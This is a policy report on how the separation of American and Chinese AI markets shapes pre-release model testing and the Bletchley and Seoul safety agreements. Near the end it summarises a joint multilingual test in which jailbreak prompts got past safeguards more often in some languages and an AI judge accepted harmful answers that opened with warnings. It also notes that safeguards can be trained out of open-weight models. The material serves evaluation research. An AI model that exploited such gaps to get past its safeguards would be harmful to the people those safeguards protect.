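# Chinese and Western AI developers under separate jurisdictions, and what this does to international AI safety agreements

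## Why testing depends on where developers and users are

Companies based in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time. Many governments want someone outside the company to test these models, mainly because a capable enough model might help people attack computer networks or make chemical and biological weapons. A government can most easily test the models of companies that are based on its territory or want to sell there. The American and Chinese industries developed in separate markets. The leading American companies do not offer their models in China, and Chinese developers began with mainly Chinese users.

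This split has shaped international agreements on AI safety. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, a group of governments and companies backed testing before release. Since then, the United States and its partners have formed working arrangements for tests with each other, while agreements that include China have stayed general. Political distrust is part of the reason, but governments also often have no way to get a foreign developer to hand over a model, and they would need one even without distrust.

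### What a test before release can show

In pre-deployment testing, someone outside the company examines a model before its release. The developer must consent or be legally required to give access, because until release the model is on computers that the developer controls. Testing after release needs neither, because a tester can open an account with the public service. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters (the "weights"), the tester can also copy the files and work on them in private.

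Most obviously, post-release testers miss models that the developer has not released. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body within the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If testers find something alarming before release, the developer can retrain the model or withhold it. After release, the developer of an online service can still withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

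Safeguards are a second obstacle. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often place filters around them. A tester who asks a public chatbot to help with a cyberattack and gets a refusal learns that the safeguards held that time, but very little about whether the underlying model could have helped. The model's underlying ability is usually more important for national security, because users keep finding ways past safeguards. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST reports. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because a competent tester can remove many of the refusals by training the model further. Testing an open-weight model after release is therefore considerably more informative than testing a closed service.

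In either case, a tester cannot get the company's own records of how it trained the model, what its internal safety tests found and how it plans to deploy the model. With them, a tester could check, for instance, whether the test questions were in the training data, which would make a good score meaningless. A bill now before the US Congress, the American AI Security Act, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) such information along with the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

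### Four holds on a developer

A government can have influence over a developer in four ways, which differ greatly in strength: the company and its staff are in the government's territory, the company wants to sell there, the government controls hosting or chips the company needs, or the company consents.

A government's strongest hold over a developer comes from the developer being in its territory. On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on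 the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and covered the company's own foreign employees, so it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. It did so that evening. By Monday its technical staff were meeting Commerce Department officials, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

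Lutnick used export-control law, which does not cover testing, and he gave no reason for the order in his letter. Yet within three days the government was meeting with the company's engineers to discuss specific security problems. The British or Chinese government probably could not have achieved the same. The Chinese government has comparable power over Chinese companies. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters must register transfers of these technologies from that day, before the list is final. This requirement applies to them because they are in China, regardless of where their customers are.

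A government can also set conditions for selling in its market. China does this for generative AI, and the EU's AI Act imposes duties for models on the EU market wherever the developer is based. The more a developer depends on a market, the more leverage that market's government has, so a company with large European revenue will accept many EU requirements that a company with no European customers can ignore.

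Control over hosting and chips gives governments a third kind of leverage. A government can order the operator of a data centre on its soil to stop running a model. Microsoft's cloud service in China shows how fully a country can bring hosting under its own jurisdiction. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a Beijing law firm's guide for foreign companies, describes the service as physically separate from Microsoft's global cloud and run by an independent Chinese operator, 21Vianet. Advanced chips matter earlier, because developers need them for training. The United States restricts their export to China, but GZERO Media in 2024 described the purpose of those controls as denying Beijing an advantage. Washington could conceivably offer chips in return for tests, but that would conflict with the aim of denial.

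Nearly all government testing of American models before release depends on the developers' consent. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024 continue in an updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The next month President Trump signed an order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it directs agencies to design a scheme under which developers "may—but are not required to" give the government early access to certain models for up to 30 days. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI, but the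 American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, which fall short of government testing. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation and has no statutory right to access a model before release.

The American AI Security Act would change this for the United States. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026, and it is now in committee. The NSA would get 30 days to evaluate a model, and possibly 30 more, and the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

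When testing is voluntary, the company decides what the tester sees and for how long. American developers' consent to testing by CAISI is probably not entirely free, though. The department that runs CAISI also shut down Anthropic's two best models in an afternoon, and other American developers will have noticed. A foreign testing body that relies on voluntary cooperation isn't backed by a department with similar power over them.

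### How the two markets came apart

Both sides created the barrier between them, for different reasons. China's main instrument is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other regulators issued the measures on 10 July 2023. They took effect on 15 August.

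Article 2 of China's generative AI rules, as translated in AppInChina's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), applies them to services that generate text, images, audio, video and other content for the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public are exempt. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without being subject to the rules.

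In China, providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) explains. They must also meet data protection duties and ensure that content respects "core socialist values" and avoids what the authorities prohibit. A later national standard on basic safety requirements, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, builds on technical guidance that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A pass under this system shows a foreign government that the service met Chinese rules for public services, but does not by itself show what the model could do for a hacker if its safeguards were off, which is the sort of question CAISI's testers examine.

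In practice, a company with its own generative AI service files it with the national regulator (备案), while a company whose application only calls a model already on file needs a simpler registration (登记) with the local authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice of 20 November on completed filings, lists totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications at the end of October, up 133 and 224 respectively in two months. These totals should not be read as numbers of models or companies, as ABC Color warns.

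This scheme doesn't ban foreign models by name. Under Article 20, if a service from abroad reaches users in China without meeting Chinese rules, the CAC is to have the relevant bodies take technical measures against it, which means blocking it. A foreign developer could in theory comply, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise their clients that this is hardly realistic, given the obstacles in filing, controlling content and establishing who answers to the regulator. Most foreign companies use a Chinese model instead. Mercedes-Benz completed the formalities for its in-car assistant in November 2025 with a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Volvo's assistant also uses a ByteDance model. Siemens filed a model in its own right in December 2025. In every such case, the party that files is a legal entity inside China, so the Chinese government can enforce its rules against it.

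American companies then restricted Chinese access from their side. OpenAI had never officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the Chinese authorities had long blocked the app. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese developers nevertheless used proxies and servers abroad to reach OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. In June 2024 OpenAI told them that it would start blocking this traffic on 9 July. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described the move as enforcement of an existing policy, and reported that two Chinese developers, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, immediately invited OpenAI's users to switch to their own products. According to GZERO Media, neither government had forced OpenAI to act. In June 2026, OpenAI's list of countries with API support still did not include mainland China, Hong Kong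 or Macao.

Anthropic, whose terms already excluded users in China, went further in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies from using Claude, wherever they operate, if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use Claude's outputs to train competing models, a technique called distillation.

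Enforcement has been imperfect. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, and by July 2026 Anthropic was stepping up detection, according to Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*. In the autumn it closed the accounts of users in Hong Kong who had connected through virtual private networks. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), relaying a *South China Morning Post* report, confirms that the mainland, Hong Kong and Macao were still not on the list of supported regions in October. This access matters for competition between the companies, but it gives Beijing no leverage over Anthropic, because Anthropic is trying to remove its Chinese users and would not do much to keep them.

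### Three developers, three governments

The table shows how the holds combine for three simplified developers. The first is an American company that sells in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. The second is a Chinese home-market developer, meaning a company that offers its models only, or almost only, to users in the country where it is based. The third is a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. The table covers the American, British and Chinese governments as of the end of November 2026.

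| Developer | Who can demand a test before release? | Who has commercial leverage? | Who can only test afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company selling in the US, UK and EU | None of the three under a testing law. The US and UK test by consent, and the US can also restrict a model through export controls | The US and the UK | China, and only by getting round the company's ban on Chinese users |
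| Chinese home-market developer | China, through the security assessment for public services | China | The US and the UK, if the public service accepts users abroad |
| Chinese developer that publishes its weights | China for the public service at home, less clearly for the weights themselves | China. The US and the UK have a little, through companies and agencies at home that use the model | The US and the UK, with the weights in hand |

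China does not test Anthropic's models before deployment, and it would have trouble testing them afterwards too. A Chinese state laboratory that opened an ordinary Claude account to run tests would be breaking Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic might well close the account before the tests were done. It is easier for American and British testers to test Chinese developers' models, and much easier if the weights are public.

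China's power over the publication of weights is uncertain. The Interim Measures govern services to the Chinese public, and putting a file online for anyone to download may not count as such a service. The export rules proposed in October 2026 may close that gap, but ChinaTalk points out that it is still unclear what counts as exporting an AI model, since a model is not a physical object that crosses a border.

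The second row contains the central difficulty. In most industries, foreign testing works because sellers want access to a foreign market and that country's government can refuse it. A carmaker, for example, submits its cars to another country's crash tests because it hopes to sell them there. A developer that serves only its home market doesn't gain a market by accepting a foreign test, and the foreign government can't pressure it by blocking sales.

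The developer would also give up a great deal, because the useful kind of test requires an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and perhaps the training records too. CAISI's agreements allow evaluators from across the US government to test models in classified environments, and the Gottheimer-Lawler bill would make the NSA the recipient. A Chinese company would be handing its most valuable asset to a rival state's intelligence services and getting nothing it could sell in return. A Western company would face the same problem with China. Anthropic sells in many countries, so it is not a home-market developer, but it is in the same position with respect to China because it chose to give up that market. Its stated reason is the fear that Chinese companies must cooperate with Chinese intelligence, so it is very unlikely to send a Chinese regulator a model with its safeguards off.

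Even without present sales abroad, a Chinese company might plausibly accept a foreign test to protect its reputation or because it hopes to expand abroad later. That would restore some of the ordinary leverage. But a company with serious plans to sell abroad is moving out of the second row. The hope of future sales also gives no leverage over companies that have decided to sell only at home, and a safety agreement would need to cover those too.

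Publishing weights brings Chinese developers users in America and Europe, but it may give governments there little leverage to require testing. According to ChinaTalk, openness has won these developers trust, global adoption and brand recognition, at some cost in revenue. A foreign government can threaten some of those gains. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill which Gottheimer and Representative Nick LaLota introduced in October 2026, would keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. That might hurt a developer's standing, but the bill bans use at home without offering the developer a way to win approval by submitting to a test. A developer that charges nothing for its weights also loses less from such a ban than a carmaker loses when a country bars its cars.

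If a developer's users are mostly in its home country, only that country's government has real power over it. For American or British testers to learn anything about a Chinese model before its release, the Chinese government will usually have to order the test, permit it, or run it and share the results. Beijing depends on Washington in the same way for tests of the leading American models, and Washington currently asks its developers for tests but does not require them.

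## November 2023: the Bletchley summit and its two agreements

The first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, produced two agreements. On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, joined the EU in a general declaration on the risks of advanced AI. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed a plan for testing new models. Neither China nor any Chinese company was among them.

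### The dispute over inviting China

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government at first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries". By late September 2023, two of his ministers, Oliver Dowden and James Cleverly, were defending a decision to invite China, according to Asian Lite's *AI a danger for multilateralism, says Dowden* (2023), though the terms of the invitation were still unsettled. An editorial in the state-owned China Daily (2023) called it "ludicrous" that a Chinese delegation might attend only to await the decisions of like-minded countries, and blamed American objections.

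A week before the summit, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation. She said Beijing saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security", according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, an article on the trade site Telecoms.com. She reminded Sunak that Britain had decided in 2020 to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks, partly over similar concerns. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), she wanted the government to work with allies instead.

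Sunak answered in a speech on 26 October that no AI strategy was serious without "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports a similar argument from Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University. He said that China and the United States were the two major developers of frontier models, so a declaration without China would have left out one of them. *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (Global Times, 2023) cites a broker's count that Chinese companies had launched at least 130 large language models, 40% of the world's total, compared with 50% for the United States. Those figures somewhat overstate China's position, as Ding noted that ChatGPT sometimes beat Baidu's Ernie Bot, the best-known Chinese chatbot,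 even on prompts in Chinese.

Truss's worry applies much more to joint testing than to a declaration. Testing a model with a rival can reveal what the model can do and how to get past its safeguards, while signing a statement of shared concern gives away no technology. The British government seems to have seen the difference. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, refers to earlier reports that the government had considered keeping Chinese delegates out of half the sessions for fear of spying.

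LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023) reported that even after China accepted, Sunak could not say with "100% certainty" that its officials would come. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China on 17 October, and Chatham House thought China was keeping open the option of withdrawing late.

### 1 November: the Bletchley Declaration

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, who shared the stage with US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the opening session. He offered more dialogue on AI safety and said that all countries, whatever their size, "have equal rights to develop and use AI", according to an official translation quoted by NDTV. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that he took the remark about equal rights as a reference to the American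 chip controls. Wu also defended the open release of AI models.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists China and the Western powers as participants, along with India, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, together with some narrow systems that could cause comparable harm. The participants were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. Sunak had wanted the warning about catastrophic harm. Bloomberg (2023) had seen a draft two weeks earlier that already contained the phrase "catastrophic harm", and China accepted the final text with the warning still in it.

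The declaration also covers testing. The countries agreed that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, "including through systems for safety testing". Governments were to build "respective risk-based policies", including evaluation metrics, testing tools and public expertise, and they recognised that approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. China therefore endorsed safety testing in principle, but the text leaves each government to oversee its own developers in its own way. No government agreed to give another government's testers access to a model or to share its own testers' findings.

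Drexel thought that anyone who saw the United States and China coming together at the summit was missing the larger picture, because Washington had "declared something close to economic war on China". Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation despite bad relations. His example shows that rivals can make a narrow agreement, but the Bletchley Declaration may not have been one, since a government could sign it without changing anything it did at home.

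### 2 November: the testing statement

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises three roundtables chaired by British ministers on the second day, which covered priorities for the next five years and future cooperation. Sunak chaired a smaller session of senior government representatives. That day, all the countries at the summit, including China, also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and to nominate experts to advise on it.

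In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between "like-minded governments and AI companies" to test new models before their release. The governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the EU. Eight of the ten companies were American: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Mistral AI of France and Google DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory, which the British counted separately.

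Sunak made the agreement sound firmer than it was. Its text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a chair's statement of a session's conclusions, in which participants mostly "recognise", "plan" and "acknowledge". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is clearer about the companies' role, recording that they would support independent testing of the next versions of their models. Governments also varied in their enthusiasm. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Singapore announced a partnership with Britain's new AI Safety Institute, but Germany was only "interestedly taking notice" of it and looking forward to exploring cooperation. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the House of Commons science committee, welcomed the deal but told PoliticsHome that if a government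 found something dangerous in a model, "the mechanism for acting has not been determined".

Sunak also used the speech to answer his critics at home. Some had said he shouldn't invite China and others that he would never get an agreement with it, and he said "both were wrong". China did sign one of the two texts, but Sunak had not publicly asked it to sign the harder one. UKTN (2023) reports that he also admitted he could not be sure China would keep to its agreements.

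### How the wording leaves out a Chinese home-market developer

The testing statement is written as if developers work in one participating country and sell in others, although it mentions neither China nor markets. None of its steps apply to a Chinese company that serves only Chinese users.

The participating governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", under their own laws. The United States is therefore responsible for OpenAI's models and France for Mistral's. China did not take part, so no participant took on responsibility for having models developed there tested. If China had joined under the same wording, the Chinese government would have taken on that responsibility, and no foreign government would have gained a right to see the models.

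The government in charge may then work with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities as appropriate". Washington could, for example, bring in British testers for an American model. The statement does not define aligned interests, so each government decides which others qualify. Britain's 2023 foreign policy review, quoted by Chatham House, had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". Beijing was also unlikely to see its interests as aligned with those of Washington, which was restricting its supply of chips. The wording therefore gave the Chinese government no reason to bring in American or British testers for a Chinese developer's model.

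Governments also planned to share test results, where they could do so safely, with countries where the model "will be deployed". If an American company is about to launch a model in Japan, the Japanese government can expect to hear what the testers found. If a Chinese developer launches a model only in China, there is no other country to share the results with. The condition would also have given China no claim to results on OpenAI's models, even as a full participant, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there.

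Where a model is deployed is a reasonable guide to who needs the results when the model endangers its own users, but a poor guide for the national security risks the participants had in mind. A hacker in China could use a model available only there to attack a Japanese hospital, and the statement did not provide for warning Japan, because the model was not deployed in Japan.

Another provision preserves the powers of governments "where frontier AI models are deployed" to protect their own citizens. A government can therefore use access to its market to regulate foreign developers, but it has no such authority over those that sell only at home. China took a similar position in its Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping presented two weeks before the summit. Under the initiative, those who supply AI to another country must obey that country's laws and accept its jurisdiction.

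The scheme works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer that publishes its weights cannot know in which countries others will deploy them. According to the chair's summary, participants at the summit debated open-source models, but the testing statement contains nothing about them.

### What China did on the second day

On 2 November the Reuters journalists Sandle, Coulter and colleagues wrote that China was not on the list for the testing agreement and that its representatives "were not included in the second day of talks". The next day the Chinese science ministry contradicted this, saying that Wu had attended a top-level ministerial meeting on 2 November. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, Britain had not listed China among the like-minded participants, and Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. The ministry referred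 questions about the arrangements to the British, and a British spokesperson would not discuss individual countries.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council accepted this account a few days later. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) describes Wu as present at the closed government leaders' meetings and notes that nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. The later Reuters report, that Wu was at Bletchley on the second day and sat in at least one closed senior-level meeting, should therefore replace the earlier one. It is less certain that he was in the room when the others settled the testing statement, because there were several sessions that day. China was not a party to that statement.

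Dowden had given the public reason in advance, telling Bloomberg Television on 1 November that like-minded countries would be working together in some sessions, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join".

### Why China was not a party

The evidence best supports the explanation that the host excluded China. Dowden spoke before the session, and the government had been considering for weeks which parts of the summit China should attend. When a journalist asked why China had not been invited to discuss model testing, Sunak replied, according to Sandle and colleagues, that it was right to invite China to parts of the summit and that this fitted a policy of engaging where possible while protecting against risks. He did not suggest that China had turned anything down.

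Beijing may still have refused, or made clear that it would. Reuters mentions speculation that China did not back the agreement and that Britain wanted to show a united front. The Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal, which leaves open whether anyone had asked it to. Chinese officials had reasons to stay away from a text built on "aligned interests". Nine days after the summit, China's ambassador in London objected to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress in AI (Zheng, 2023, *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article*). In the same article he called for a system of risk testing and assessment, so Beijing probably objected more to the other participants than to the testing. China may also have been both unwilling and excluded, since Britain may have chosen not to offer it a text that it was expected to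 reject.

Reuters suggests that diplomatic rank may also have mattered, because Wu was junior to the others in a meeting that included the US vice-president and the president of the European Commission. Rank could well explain the photograph, but it explains the list poorly, because the list names governments, not individuals, and Wu had been senior enough to represent China in the declaration the day before.

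No official on either side appears to have cited the lack of a shared market as the reason for China's absence from the testing agreement. That explanation is inferred from the text, and the list of participants only partly supports it. Australia, Italy, Japan and Singapore had no developer among the ten companies, but American companies sold there, so the promised test results were of some use to them. China could not have benefited in that way. But American chatbots were also available in India and Brazil, which both signed the declaration and are not on the testing list, so a shared market was evidently not enough for inclusion. Political alignment fits the list better, and the same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration six months later.

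The lack of a shared market better explains why China's signature would have changed so little. Beijing would still have been in charge of testing Chinese models, with no duty to report on those released only in China, and it would have received no information on American models that their makers kept out of China. It would have shared in the rest of the plan, which covered best practices, staff exchanges, joint research and common testing methods. None of that requires a model to be sold in both countries, yet the participants excluded China from it too.

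## From 2024: the Seoul summit and joint testing among allies

Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. China's government signed neither of the summit's two government texts, but one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined 15 other companies in making safety promises. Over the next two years, many of the governments behind the Bletchley testing statement built a network of testing institutes and ran tests together. They shared a good deal about how to test models, but access to unreleased models still depended on the companies that developed them, nearly all of which were American.

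### What the governments signed

On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had adopted the Bletchley testing statement, agreed the Seoul Declaration (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. They also called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase the Chinese government would probably have wanted removed.

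The declaration's annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), starts from the Bletchley testing statement. It lists steps the leaders may take, such as monitoring safety incidents, building tests and datasets together, and sharing information about models "as appropriate". The leaders also commend institutes for work on "commercially and publicly available AI systems". No government promised another access to a model before its release.

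Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement the next day. China was not among them, according to the law firm Freshfields and the list of signatories. The signatories extended beyond American allies to include India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Of the 28 countries in the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the Seoul list, which adds Mexico and New Zealand. China was therefore outside the broad agreement less than seven months after joining the Bletchley Declaration. The list does not show whether China declined to sign or the hosts left it out.

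The ministers went further than the Bletchley Declaration by planning to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe. Their examples were a model that helps non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight. They also recognised that they had a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks. As at Bletchley, each government would be responsible for its own developers, so even if China had signed, nobody abroad would have gained a right to test Chinese models.

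### Why Zhipu could sign, and what it promised

The companies' promises are called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the 16 original signatories. Most were American, and the others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The Chinese signatory was Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models. The UK government highlighted the companies from China and the Middle East in its announcement. Its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

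Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. In the framework, the company would set thresholds beyond which it considered a model's risks intolerable, explain how it chose them, and say how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below the thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also promised to assess risks before deployment and to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses.

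Zhipu could make these promises without the Chinese government signing anything, because the British and South Korean governments collected the commitments directly from the companies. Beijing also had little to object to in the text, because most of its references to governments are to a company's "home government", defined as the government of the country where the company is headquartered. Companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for instance by independent testers, their home governments, or other bodies those governments consider suitable. They should share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments.

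Zhipu's home government is China's, so the company could keep every one of these promises without showing a British or American official an unreleased model. Signing also put it on a list with OpenAI and Google, which was useful publicity a month before it courted OpenAI's Chinese users. The promise may still have been sincere. A published framework would let outsiders see what Zhipu considered too dangerous to release and later hold it to that.

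It is unclear whether Zhipu has published the framework. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, and Zhipu was not among them. Zhipu may have published one since, or may regard the commitments that Chinese companies have made among themselves since late 2024 as a substitute. The Seoul text created no body to check compliance, so a company that missed the deadline faced no penalty beyond embarrassment.

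### The Network

The international network that the leaders wanted launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Compared with the leaders' list at Seoul, Germany and Italy were missing and Kenya was new. China was not a member and still is not. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that, at the launch, funders committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content and the members reviewed the results of their first joint test.

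In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the Network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with the technology. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted the dropped word in its headline.

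American politics probably had something to do with it, because staying in a network that kept the word "safety" in its name would have been awkward for the Americans. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department had dropped the word from the name of its US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. Commerce Secretary Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name.

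CAISI's new instructions probably also made Chinese membership less likely. The department told it to assess "adversary AI systems", including for possible backdoors, and to represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. Those tasks would make it hard for CAISI to work with a Chinese institute as an ordinary partner.

Since then the Network has mostly written guidance. In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarised members' views in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that testers should say in advance what they want to find out, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not settled how to test a whole product as opposed to the model inside it, or how much to publish when a test reveals a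 dangerous ability.

The members had completed their first best-practice document by the time they met again in Seoul in July, alongside a machine-learning conference. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document is for evaluators outside the companies. It covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, keep records and get a model to perform as well as it can (capability elicitation). Elicitation greatly affects results, because a tester who writes poor instructions or gives the model too few tools will underestimate the model's abilities. Members plan to write next about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools.

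### Three joint tests

The members have also tested models together. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied the three published joint exercises and recorded what each of the ten members did.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test before the San Francisco meeting, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes as a proof of concept. According to a summary by Korea AISI, the South Korean member, the model was Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights the American company Meta had made public. The testers gave it school-level mathematics problems, questions about short texts, and general-knowledge questions in several languages. None of these would show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The pilot tested the institutes' methods more than the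 model. The Korean summary reports that tests in several languages proved feasible but that the institutes needed to align their methods.

Singapore then led a larger exercise on whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that it covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France's Mistral AI and Gemma 2 from Google. The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They translated all or some of these into each of nine languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Singapore ran the tests and used another AI model to judge the answers. Native speakers from the institutes then judged the same answers.

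Humans judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not show which model got which score. Safeguards were slightly weaker in most non-English languages than in English, though results for both models stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English ones. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking prompts, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

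The AI judge disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, disagreement was 5% or less. Most often, the AI judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. For example, a user gave a man's name and address and asked whether a lock of his hair would work for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test needs and recommended legal advice. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human judge thought it helped the user carry out the test.

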